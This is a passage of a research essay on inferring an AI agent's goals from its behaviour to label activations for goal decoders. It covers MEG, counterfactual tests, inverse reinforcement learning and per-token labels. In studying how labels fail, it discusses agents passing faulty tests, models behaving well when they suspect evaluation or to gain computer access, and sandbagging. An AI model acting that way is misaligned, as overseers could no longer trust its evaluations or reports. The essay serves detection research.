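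Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is ice on the ground, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, the two figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this and wanted cheese would choose left. It would also choose left if the cheese stayed put but the ice usually carried it in the opposite direction to the one it chose.

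The test can also separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose we change the environment so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Similarly, we could tell the agent saving for a train ticket that a lottery will now decide who gets tickets, and then change how much its work pays. If it still adapts its work to the pay, it wants money for something other than the ticket.

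Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every intervention. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the true goal is missing, the procedure labels its direct causes as goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the procedure classifies agency only as present or absent, whereas MEG measures its degree.

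### Changing the situation or retraining the policy

The mouse can adapt because it learns about the change before settling on a policy. Most agents trained by reinforcement learning cannot do this, because their policies are frozen after training. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that such a policy is generally not an agent by their definition, but the training process that produced it is one. A thermostat likewise would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

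Testing the training process can give a different answer from testing the frozen policy. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The training process adapts to where the reward is, so a label based on retraining would be "coin". That would be wrong for activations from the original agent, which ignores the coin.

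Retraining also changes the network's weights, so the new policy's behaviour is not direct evidence about activations recorded from the old one. To label a frozen model, an experimenter has to change the situation and observe how the same policy behaves.

Language models blur the distinction, because an experimenter can describe new consequences in the prompt. If we tell a model that the command "left" now moves it right, it can adjust its moves without any change to its weights. This makes a frozen model more like the mouse that knows about the ice. A model that doesn't adapt may have misunderstood the instruction or found it hard to follow.

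### Matched pairs for a language-model agent

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a faulty function, and the candidate goals are "make the function correct" and "make the tests pass". In most projects, the same code achieves both. We can separate them by copying a project and changing one test to expect a wrong value. An agent pursuing the first goal should write the same code in both versions, while an agent pursuing the second should write code for the copy that returns the wrong value. As with the coin, the pair is a robustness test of the first goal and a counterfactual test of the second. The experimenter should write down both predictions before running the agent, since almost any change in behaviour can be made to fit some goal afterwards.

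The two versions of a test should differ only in the change being tested. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) represents an agent and its environment as a causal model with four main variables: the prompt, the action, the environment's feedback and the agent's final report. The model treats the environment's randomness as a separate input, such as a random seed. Using the same seed in both versions prevents a chance event, such as a tool failing in only one of them, from looking like an effect of the change. This usually requires a simulated environment, which may only approximate the real one.

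The model's own output is also random. Suppose it writes correct code 80 per cent of the time and code that satisfies the faulty test 20 per cent of the time, whichever version it sees. Two independent runs will then differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time, and half of those differences will be in the direction that "make the tests pass" predicts. The model would therefore have a counterfactual consistency of 0.16 even though the change has no effect on its output. Comparing frequencies over several runs of each version gives a better estimate, as does running the unchanged version twice to see how often its results differ by chance.

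What counts as a difference in behaviour also matters. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing individual tokens is often inadequate for these agents, because their actions are only implicit in the text they write. For example, two programs can use different variable names but do the same thing. For the coding agent, we should compare the values that the functions return.

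Finally, each edit needs checking. *Vision* keeps an edited task only if it still runs and passes a filter for unchanged meaning. This works for robustness tests, such as renaming the project's files, but a counterfactual test needs a check that the edit changed the meaning only in the intended way.

### When the change alters something else

If the agent does not notice the change, its behaviour will stay the same whatever it wants. The simulation by Doering and colleagues models belief and desire separately for this reason. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among 24 places and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. A pedestrian who walks past a favourite café because they think it is closed could seem uninterested in coffee. For the coding agent, we can check whether it opened the file containing the faulty test and exclude the pairs in which it did not.

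A change in difficulty can look like a change of goal. Moving a coin may put it behind a monster, and an agent that fails to reach it may still be pursuing it. Arghal and colleagues avoided this problem in their robustness tests by rotating and reflecting their mazes, which keeps the shortest path the same length. Difficulty is harder to hold constant in counterfactual changes. Writing code that satisfies one wrong test and several right ones may be harder than writing a correct function, so an agent could try to pass the tests and fail. We can check whether the agent is able to pass them by explicitly instructing it to satisfy the faulty test. If it still can't, we can't use the pair to infer its goal.

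Changing a prompt's content also changes its wording, and a model may react to a phrase rather than to its meaning. One control is to reword prompts by a similar amount without changing anything relevant. If behaviour switches in 30 per cent of the counterfactual pairs and 12 per cent of the reworded pairs, rewording alone could explain up to 12 of those 30 percentage points. Writing each version in several ways also shows whether the result depends on a single phrase.

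The model may also respond to signs that it is being evaluated. An obviously wrong expected value in a test could be such a sign, and a model that would normally do anything to pass might then write correct code. The pair would support the label "make the function correct", which would be wrong for ordinary use. One can put both the correct and the faulty test into realistic-looking and artificial-looking projects to separate the effect of the test from the effect of the setting. If the agent satisfies the faulty test in 40 per cent of the realistic projects and 5 per cent of the artificial ones, signs of evaluation are affecting its behaviour.

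Some candidate goals differ only in whether they depend on observation, such as "complete the user's task" and "complete the user's task while the user is watching". To separate them, the experimenter needs to change the signs that the model is being observed. But the model's behaviour depends on what it infers from those signs, and the experimenter controls only the signs. If the model infers that every version might be a test, it may behave well in all of them, and comparing the versions would then fail to separate the two goals.

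## When does behaviour give the wrong label, or none?

A label taken from behaviour can be wrong or missing for four reasons. The agent may lack the skill to pursue its goal, several goals may fit its behaviour, one goal may have many descriptions, or the agent may be behaving well as a means to another goal. Depending on the cause, researchers can drop the example from the training set, soften its label or run another test.

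### When the agent lacks the skill

An agent that pursues a goal badly can look as if it had a different goal or none. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* corrects for this with the following measure:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with the agent's capabilities − random return)

The return is the total reward for a task, and the random return is the average return of an agent that acts at random. Suppose the random return is 10, and the agent earns 14 but could earn 18 with its abilities. Its goal-directedness (GD) is then (14 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.5. If its abilities had allowed only 14, the same performance would have scored 1. A score above 1 means that the estimate of the agent's abilities was too low.

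We can use this for labelling by calculating GD for each candidate goal. In the invented example below, we first count how often a maze agent reaches the exit and how often it collects the key. We then tell it to do only one of these, to find out how often it can succeed.

| Candidate goal | Random agent | Observed agent | Agent told to do only this | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | 5% | 30% | 35% | 0.83 |
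| Collect the key | 25% | 45% | 95% | 0.29 |

"Exit" is the better label, although raw success would give "key". The agent reached the exit nearly as often as it could, but it usually didn't collect the key, even though it could have done so almost every time.

The correction becomes unreliable when the agent can barely beat chance. If it reached the exit in only 8 of 100 runs when told to, the denominator would be 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points from the uncertainty in the 8 per cent alone. When an agent cannot pursue a goal, its behaviour gives almost no evidence of whether it is trying to, so these examples should be dropped.

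The study itself used a different way to estimate ability. Its language models stacked virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, in four tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height.
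- In Cognitive Effort, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of as similar a height as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it also had to build those towers. The environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones, and 20 per cent of the time it added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to its reply.
- The Combined Task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

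The researchers estimated how well a model could do on a task by testing it on each part separately. For Information Gathering, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that made errors of this size and always stacked the two blocks with the highest estimates.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but both still seemed to fall slightly short of their abilities on Information Gathering and the Combined Task. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and the length of the text the models had to process did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went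 ahead without them.

In Plan and Execute, there was also a gap between what models could do and what they did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower to order, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these scores may not describe current ones.

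Thomas Kwa criticises the test in an online commentary, *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind). He points out that the test was already close to saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and even GPT-4 above 70 per cent, so it could not show whether later models were more goal-directed. He adds that it works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, and only if performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole.

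Saturation matters less for labelling, where we compare several goals for one model and don't need to rank models. The need for divisible tasks is a bigger problem, because it is hard to say how a task like repairing a large program divides into separate parts, or how skill at each part would combine. In such cases we would have to tell the agent to pursue each candidate goal, as in the maze example, and trust that it does its best.

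A low score for one goal can also mean that the model is pursuing another. The study measured only goals stated in the prompt, and the researchers point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. "Finish quickly" might then be the right label for a model that measures each block once. We could test this by letting the model request twenty measurements in one action. If it then took many, it was probably pursuing the tower goal while also trying to limit the number of steps.

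### When several goals fit

Skill is no help if two goals recommend the same actions. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

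(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a contains the same probabilities if the agent takes action a, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. The condition holds when the agent would never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

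Each of these conditions is a linear inequality, so infinitely many reward functions usually satisfy them all. R = 0 always satisfies them, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. The kind that matters for labels is experimental unidentifiability, which comes from watching the agent in too few environments.

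They give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to square x. It might value only x, or also a square y that lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls of the maze can reveal that it values y too. Another maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely can find the reward function to any desired precision. The procedure has two stages:

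1. Give the agent a choice between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each experiment halves the number of states that could be the most valuable. Repeat this for the least valuable.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between keeping that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds of the gamble, halving the range each time, until the agent is almost indifferent.

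The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, about 21 experiments are enough.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment and have the same reward function in all of them. The reward must depend only on the state, and the experimenter must see the whole policy and be able to make any action lead to any state. Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only move the walls of a 10 by 10 maze. The largest reward was 10, and the best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5. They prove that repeatedly choosing the maze that rules out the most reward functions comes close to the best possible plan. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017)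 also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, so as to infer rewards that carry over to new tasks.

Real agents make mistakes, which can help identify their goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses optimal agents and two kinds of imperfect agent, including the maximum-causal-entropy kind that MEG uses as its model. An optimal agent's behaviour shows which policies are best but usually not how the others rank. The imperfect agents' behaviour shows the whole ranking, because how often they make a mistake depends on how much reward they lose by it.

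Even then, two changes to the reward function leave the behaviour of an imperfect agent exactly as it was. One is potential shaping, which replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function of the state. In a maze, this could mean paying the agent for each step towards the exit and charging it for each step away. The payments cancel out along any route, apart from a term that depends on where the agent started.

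The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose that moving right in a windy maze leads to square A or square B with equal probability, and moving left leads to a square worth 0.5. One reward function gives 1 to both A and B. Another gives 100 to A and −98 to B. Moving right is worth 1 on average under both, so behaviour cannot show which one the agent has. If the wind changes so that the probabilities become 49 per cent for A and 51 per cent for B, moving right is still worth 1 under the first function but −0.98 under the second, so an agent with the second function should go left.

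This is why Skalse and Abate can prove that a reward function learned in one environment may be badly wrong in another, however small the difference between the two. Theirs is a worst-case result, but a search over all the functions a neural network can represent could easily return a reward like "100 for A and −98 for B", which few people would list as a candidate goal. A label from such a search should therefore apply only to the environment that produced it. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues (2021) reduced the ambiguity for maximum-causal-entropy agents by combining evidence from several environments, so this remedy does not require perfect agents.

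Inference also depends on having the right model of the agent's mistakes. Skalse and Abate show that the maximum-causal-entropy model still gives the correct ranking of policies if its rationality parameter is wrong, but tolerates no other error. MEG estimates that parameter itself, so errors in the estimate should not change the ranking. However, agents that slip at random, like those in CliffWorld, don't match the model, so a search could return a reward function that ranks policies wrongly.

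A decoder with a fixed list of goals faces a much easier problem. In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) point out that some of their negative results may no longer hold if we know the reward function belongs to a restricted set. Such a result needs two reward functions that fit the same behaviour but disagree elsewhere, and the restriction may exclude every such pair. For example, if the only candidate goals are the exit and the key, it does not matter that infinitely many other reward functions also fit the behaviour.

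The experimenter then needs diverging situations, in which the candidates recommend different actions. With 16 candidates and an agent that makes no mistakes, four well-chosen situations with two actions each would be enough, since each can halve the list. With an imperfect agent, we can turn the evidence into a soft label. Suppose it does what its goal recommends 90 per cent of the time, and the exit and the key recommend opposite actions. If we start from even odds, one choice in favour of the exit gives a label of 0.9 exit and 0.1 key. A second such choice raises the exit to 0.99, while a choice in favour of the key would bring it back to 0.5. (This treats the agent's mistakes as independent.)

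If the agent has not met a situation where the two candidate goals would lead to different actions, the label stays at 0.5 for each goal. Training on that label would teach the decoder to output even odds for those activations, even if they contained a clear sign of one goal. The example should therefore stay out of the training set until a further test separates the goals.

Even with a short list, a surprising choice may reflect the agent's beliefs rather than its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that we know what an agent values, that it maximises expected utility, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have watched it. They prove that we may still be unable to predict its choices once that environment changes.

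The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A separate drug fixes patients' blood pressure at a particular level, which two in five patients already have without it. Among those patients, A works half the time and B always works. If every patient took the separate drug, the other three-fifths would also have that blood pressure, and nobody has observed how A or B works for them at that level.

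| What the AI believes about the other three-fifths | Expected success of A | Expected success of B | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B works for all of them and A for none | 20% | 100% | B |
| A works for all of them and B for none | 80% | 40% | A |

Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen, and in both cases its goal is to cure patients. An observer who expected B and saw A might wrongly conclude that the AI had a different goal.

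Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling out a decision in new circumstances, whatever the agent believes. The condition is easier to meet when those circumstances were already common in the environment we observed. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, we cannot rule out any decision. An experimenter should therefore tell the agent exactly what has changed, and score a candidate goal only on choices where that goal implies the same decision under every plausible belief.

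### When one goal has many descriptions

Rajcic and Søgaard generalise their question of whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. They treat a goal as a set of propositions describing the state of the environment that the agent is directed towards. Adding a proposition makes the goal more specific, as when "win the tennis match" becomes "win it by a wide margin". We can also replace a proposition with a related one, as when "get the cheese" becomes "get the legal rights to the cheese".

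An experiment can often tell apart two descriptions of a goal. If a mouse goes to a piece of cheese, we can swap the cheese for a new piece and see whether the mouse still goes to it, or feed the mouse first to test whether it wants only relief from hunger. But someone has to define both goals before the test, and however many tests we run, there will be a more specific description that nobody has tried. Rajcic and Søgaard think precise definitions are highly impractical and may not extend beyond toy examples.

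Some researchers conclude that there can be no objective measure of goal-directedness. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, so it depends on the model as much as on the system.

This argument holds for the question "What does the mouse want?" when it is asked without a list of possible answers. It has less force once we fix the candidates, their utility functions and the environment, because two researchers who make the same choices will calculate the same MEG from the same policy. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

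If a decoder only needs to distinguish an agent seeking cheese from one seeking water, "cheese", "this cheese" and "relief from hunger" can share one label. Merging them is better than giving each a probability of one third, because the decoder can then learn whatever distinguishes all three from thirst. However, its output will mean only "cheese rather than water". To find out whether the mouse would leave the cheese once it had eaten, the experimenter has to split the label and run the feeding test.

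Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a variant of their grid in which a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour then reaches the black hole as reliably as any other, so we cannot tell whether the mouse was aiming for it.

Every policy gets the same utility here, so MEG's model can only give left and right equal probability, and the score is zero even if the mouse always goes left. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how we formalise the situation and on what counts as affecting the utility. We could, for instance, give +1 for entering the black hole from the left and −1 for entering it from the right. A mouse that always went left could score the maximum of 0.69 nats. But "enter from the left" is a different candidate goal, and the zero for "enter the black hole" would still be correct.

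A mouse that wanders at random past cheese within its reach also scores zero, which makes a zero hard to use as a label. We can distinguish the two cases by checking the range of attainable utilities. If the range contains a single value, the mouse could not have changed its utility, so we have no evidence about whether it pursues cheese. If the range is wide, the mouse had the chance to pursue the cheese, and its behaviour shows no sign that it did.

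A score can be low because the mouse's choices rarely matter. If its choice affects whether it gets cheese in only 3 of 100 situations, even a perfect cheese-seeker scores only about 0.02 nats per choice, so a score that low doesn't show weak interest in cheese. We should either score those three situations separately or collect more like them.

### When good behaviour serves another goal

Suppose a model has the goal of getting access to more computers and predicts that its users will grant it if it does their work well. It therefore does their work well, and the goal "do the user's work" gets the highest score. Arghal and colleagues warned about this case.

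The behavioural score may favour the goal that the model is imitating even when the true goal is added to the list of candidate goals. If the model can gain access only through the quality of its work, MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on instrumental goals implies that work quality will score at least as high as access when each is scored with its best utility function.

Here too, two goals fit the same behaviour, and a situation where they lead to different actions should separate them. We could leave a password where the model can find it and see whether the model uses it. But a model that understands the purpose of the experiment may leave the password alone whichever goal it has.

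Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the agent collects as much reward as it can in each environment, without considering what the experimenter will do with the results. If a model predicts that it will be retrained for showing an interest in access, it will make choices in their procedure as though it did not value access. The procedure will still halve the range at every step and produce a precise, consistent estimate of the wrong reward function.

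A simple calculation shows how much good behaviour such a model might produce. Let q be the probability it assigns to being in a test, g what it gains by taking access outside a test, and c what it loses by taking access during one. It expects to gain by taking access only if

(1 − q)g > qc

which means q < g / (g + c). If being caught costs nine times as much as access is worth, the model will take it only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that it is not in a test. If it always thinks there is a one in five chance of a test, it will behave well every time. Thousands of episodes would then support the same wrong label. An experimenter can make the tests harder to recognise or the opportunity more valuable, but has no direct way to measure q.

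Bellot and colleagues show that when an agent has learned to pursue something other than the utility we observe, we can infer nothing about its choices in a new environment without an assumption that links its goal to that utility. In the medical example, the AI might have its own standard of health in place of the biomarker that doctors use. If we know that it values the biomarker, it expects treatment B to do at most 0.40 worse than A. If we know only that its standard agrees with a healthy biomarker at least 90 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 0.64. With no assumed agreement it is 1, the largest difference possible. We don't know the degree of agreement for a model suspected of behaving well strategically.

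A model may also hide its abilities. Kwa suggests that unexpectedly low goal-directedness in an evaluation could be a warning sign of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Low scores could reveal sandbagging if the model did its best on the separate parts of a task and held back only on the whole. In the earlier example, returns of 10, 14 and 18 gave a score of 0.5. But if the model also held back on the parts, the researchers might estimate its best possible return at 14. Its score would then be 1, and it would appear to be trying its hardest.

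A high score would not rule out such a strategy either. Kwa expects that scheming, in which a model secretly works towards its own goal, will require a different kind of goal-directedness, more closely related to instrumental reasoning. Careful block-stacking may therefore reveal little about that kind of goal-directedness.

A model's written reasoning may sometimes show a strategy that is not apparent from its actions. Rajcic and Søgaard note that researchers have found goals in language-model agents' reasoning that deviate from the agents' instructions. They caution that reading these records by hand is subjective, and that it is uncertain how often such behaviour would arise in ordinary use.

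The behavioural label may be correct about the immediate goal. Someone who works only for the money still wants to finish the job, and a model that helps its users in order to gain access is still trying to help them with the task. The label is wrong if we take it to describe the model's ultimate goal. A narrower label, "does the user's work in the situations tested", would be accurate, but a safety researcher could not infer from it whether the model would continue to do that work with more access.

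Dropping or softening labels does not help here, because nobody can tell from the scores which examples are suspect. The errors are also worse than random ones. If 5 per cent of examples were mislabelled at random, most examples of every goal would still have the right label. But if 5 per cent of the models were strategic and all of them behaved well, they would all be mislabelled, leaving the decoder no correct example of a strategic model to learn from. The training set would need examples whose goal the experimenter knows from another source, such as models trained to pursue a hidden goal.

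## What goes wrong when a score for a whole policy labels a single forward pass?

A label that is right for a policy can be wrong for many of the activations recorded from it. MEG is an average over the situations an agent meets while following its policy, the actions it takes and all the decisions in an episode. A decoder receives the activations from only one forward pass and has to output the goal at that moment.

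The mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time makes only one decision per trial, but its score of 0.19 nats is still an average over trials with the cheese on either side, including those in which the mouse went the wrong way. With the best-fitting β, a move towards the cheese contributes log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.47 nats and a move away contributes log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.92 nats, so no single move contributes 0.19 nats.

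Fitting β to a single move doesn't give a useful score for that move either. MacDermott and colleagues note that averaging over recorded trajectories gives an estimate of MEG that approaches the true score as the number of trajectories grows. With a single move, however, the best β is infinity if the mouse went to the cheese and minus infinity if it went away, and MEG is 0.69 in both cases. If we correct for the sign of β, the score shows only whether the move served the goal.

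### From the model down to the token

Between a whole model and a single forward pass there are several levels at which one could attach a label.

| Level | What one label covers | Behavioural measures defined at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything the network does, whatever the prompt | MEG across many prompts |
| Prompt and environment | All episodes with the same instructions in the same maze | MEG, and how far the agent's action frequencies are from an optimal agent's |
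| Episode | One trajectory | Whether the agent reached the exit or picked up the key |
| Action | One move and the reasoning before it | Whether the move was optimal for the goal |
| Token | One forward pass | None |

Robustness and counterfactual consistency need at least one pair of environments, so they have no value for an episode on its own.

Scores for single forward passes can easily be averaged into a score for the whole policy, but labelling a single pass with the policy's score assumes that each pass resembles the whole. That assumption often failed in the maze experiments, where Arghal and colleagues found that the agent's share of optimal moves fell steadily with its distance from the exit, up to about 20 steps. A decoder trained to predict one score for the whole maze would have the same target two steps from the exit as eighteen steps away.

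An action is the smallest unit of behaviour that can be measured. If the agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning before a move, 200 forward passes share that move, and they may have little in common. A probe could identify the contents of the maze's squares with about 75 per cent accuracy from activations recorded before the reasoning, but with only 60 per cent accuracy from those recorded after it. A label attached to the move would be the same for both sets of activations.

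The top of the table depends on which prompts we count as part of the policy. Suppose we tell an agent to go to the exit in half its episodes and to collect the key in the other half, and it always obeys. If the two goals always require opposite moves, each scores zero over all the episodes. A third goal, "do what the prompt asks", gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agents that receive an instruction, whose goal-directedness shows fully only if the utility function can depend on the instruction. The label is then "follows instructions" for the model as a whole, but "exit" or "key" for each prompt separately.

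### One policy, one label

Suppose we choose the model level and record a million activations from one frozen policy, which we label "exit". Every activation gets the same label. A linear probe with two outputs calculates

P(exit | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe can fit these labels perfectly by setting w to zero and making b large, and it then outputs "exit" for any activation at all, including a string of random numbers. More data from the same policy would not help.

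The labels therefore have to vary, so researchers must record activations from several models, several checkpoints of one model during training, or several prompts or environments. Xu and Rivera's classifier, for instance, uses labels that differ only between models. But a decoder can then get the right answer by recognising which model, checkpoint, prompt or environment the activations came from.

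Suppose half the prompts say "go to the exit" and the other half say "collect the key". If the labels also come from the prompts, a decoder that detects the words "exit" and "key" gets every label right, even for an agent that ignores its instructions. If the labels come from behaviour and the agent nearly always obeys, the same decoder is nearly always right. The same problem arises with environments, since a decoder could learn that mazes containing a key usually have the label "key".

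Labelling whole models gives us few labels. Suppose we record a million activations from each of ten models, five labelled A and five labelled B. We have ten million activations, but only ten independent labels. Any property that is fixed within each model and happens to divide the models in the same way will predict the labels as well as the goal does. An irrelevant property with two equally likely values, such as whether a model tends to write long sentences, has a 1 in 512 chance of matching the labels, counting a match with A and B swapped. GPT-OSS-20B, the maze agent, has 2,880 numbers in its activation at each layer for each token. If each were an independent property of this kind, we would expect five or six to match the labels by chance.

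A linear probe can also combine them. With 2,880 weights and a constant, it can fit any assignment of two labels to as many as 2,881 models, provided each model's activations stay close to their average and the averages are affinely independent. The probe would also do well on new activations from the same models.

Training the decoder to predict the scores themselves makes its labels depend on another irrelevant property, where the agent spends its time. The two agents that differ only in their first move have very different scores, because that move puts one in a long corridor and the other among junctions. A decoder trained on both would do well by telling corridors from junctions. At the starting square, it would have to output a low score for one agent and a high score for the other, even though the two networks have nearly the same activations there.

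### When an agent pursues different goals at different times

Suppose a policy pursues goal A in 70 per cent of its episodes and goal B in the rest. A scores higher overall, so all the policy's activations get the label A. We can compare a decoder that always outputs A with one that reads the active goal perfectly, assuming episodes are equally long and only one goal is active in each.

| Decoder | Agreement with the label | Agreement with the active goal |
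|---|---|---|
| Always outputs A | 100% | 70% |
| Reads the active goal correctly 90% of the time | 66% | 90% |
| Reads the active goal perfectly | 70% | 100% |

Training would favour the decoder that ignores the activations, and a researcher who tested with the same labels would conclude that it was the best of the three.

Soft labels do not solve this. If every activation has the label "0.7 A, 0.3 B", the decoder with the lowest training loss always outputs those two numbers. Its average loss (cross-entropy) is 0.61 nats. A decoder that gave the active goal in each episode a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.94 nats.

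MEG can give a policy with two goals the same score as a careless policy with one. Suppose an agent pursues goal A in 70 per cent of episodes and goal B in the rest, and that A and B recommend opposite actions at every step, with equal stakes. The score for A is then 0.69 + 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.08 nats per choice. An agent that always pursued A but slipped on 30 per cent of its choices would get exactly the same score. Over ten choices, the two-goal agent always follows a single goal throughout, while the careless agent follows A throughout in only about 3 per cent of episodes. This difference doesn't affect the score, because MEG adds up the choices one by one.

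In a maze, a label based on the share of optimal moves may hide what determined the agent's route. Arghal and colleagues built mazes with two equally short routes to the exit and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of trajectories. Suppose it would otherwise have split evenly between the routes, and the key determined its route in a share c of episodes. Then 0.67 = c + (1 − c) × 0.5, so c is about 35 per cent. In those episodes, a move towards the key was usually also optimal for reaching the exit. The label would be "exit" for all of them, and the route alone would not show which episodes they were.

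### Where the evidence for a label comes from

An agent whose goal never changes still gives much more evidence of that goal in some decisions than in others. In the earlier example with 100 situations, goals A and B agree on 90, and the agent always follows A. The best model of A assigns a probability of 1 to every choice the agent makes, while the best model of B assigns 0.9 to the choices where the goals agree and 0.1 to the other 10.

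| Choices | Number | Evidence for A over B, per choice | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goals agree | 90 | −log 0.9 = 0.105 nats | 9.5 nats | 29% |
| The goals diverge | 10 | −log 0.1 = 2.303 nats | 23.0 nats | 71% |

About 71 per cent of the evidence therefore comes from a tenth of the decisions. The other decisions still provide some, even though both goals recommend the same action there, because MEG fits β separately for each goal. Accounting for the ten choices that B gets wrong makes its model less reliable everywhere, so it also predicts the other 90 less confidently.

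If we give both goals the same finite β, the two models predict the agreeing choices equally well, so all the evidence for the label comes from the ten diverging choices. Each of these contributes 2β, which is 2.20 nats if β is 1.10.

A choice's contribution can therefore depend on what the agent did elsewhere. If the ten diverging situations had never come up, the model of B would have been perfect and the 0.105 nats would have been zero, even though the network might have done the same calculations in the other 90. In a maze, a move's contribution also depends on the moves that could follow it, because the soft Q-function is calculated backwards from the last step.

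Now suppose the agent writes 200 tokens before each choice. All 20,000 forward passes get the label A, but only 2,000 of them lead up to a choice on which the goals diverge. In the other 18,000, the network could select the right action without computing anything that distinguishes A from B, for example because both goals lie to the right. So even if the label A is correct for this agent, most of the activations that carry it may contain no sign of A rather than B.

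### Standing goals and active goals

Philosophers make a related distinction between people's standing and occurrent desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them. Most of the time his desire is standing, which means it plays no role in his mind. It is occurrent only when it produces thoughts, feelings or actions.

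*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies the distinction between active and dispositional attitudes to neural networks. Active attitudes, such as a judgement the system is making now, would be in the activations, and dispositional ones would be in the weights. MEG describes how a policy behaves across many situations, which is closer to a disposition, but a decoder reads activations.

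Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logger" that lists a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. In a simple example, a chess program has the goal of winning. It judges with 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. The log contains two goals for one move, but a policy-level label would be "win" throughout. Chalmers also quotes a format for such entries proposed by the philosopher David Lewis, which records the strength and content of each belief or desire and, unlike a policy-level label, the time.

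*Occurrent states* (Bartlett, 2018) proposes that occurrent states are states that are active. On this account, we can ask which goals are active in a forward pass without settling whether the network is conscious. Some philosophers think all occurrent desires are conscious, which might suggest that a network with an "active" goal is conscious too. Bartlett rejects this view, and also the view that occurrent states are just dispositions being manifested.

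A goal can be active without controlling what the agent does. Someone who gets up to make breakfast may still want to be in bed. A decoder could correctly detect a goal like this and still be wrong about per-pass intent, because a goal counts as per-pass intent only if it guides the output.

Intentions can also come long before the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses "pure intending", as when someone intends to write a book review but has not opened the book. A coding agent might similarly decide to change a faulty test while it is still reading the project's files. Its behaviour would not show this until it edited the test, perhaps thousands of tokens later. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans that organise what we do over time. An agent with such a plan may be repairing the function, running the tests and opening a file in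 the same forward pass, and all three would be correct descriptions of what it is trying to do.

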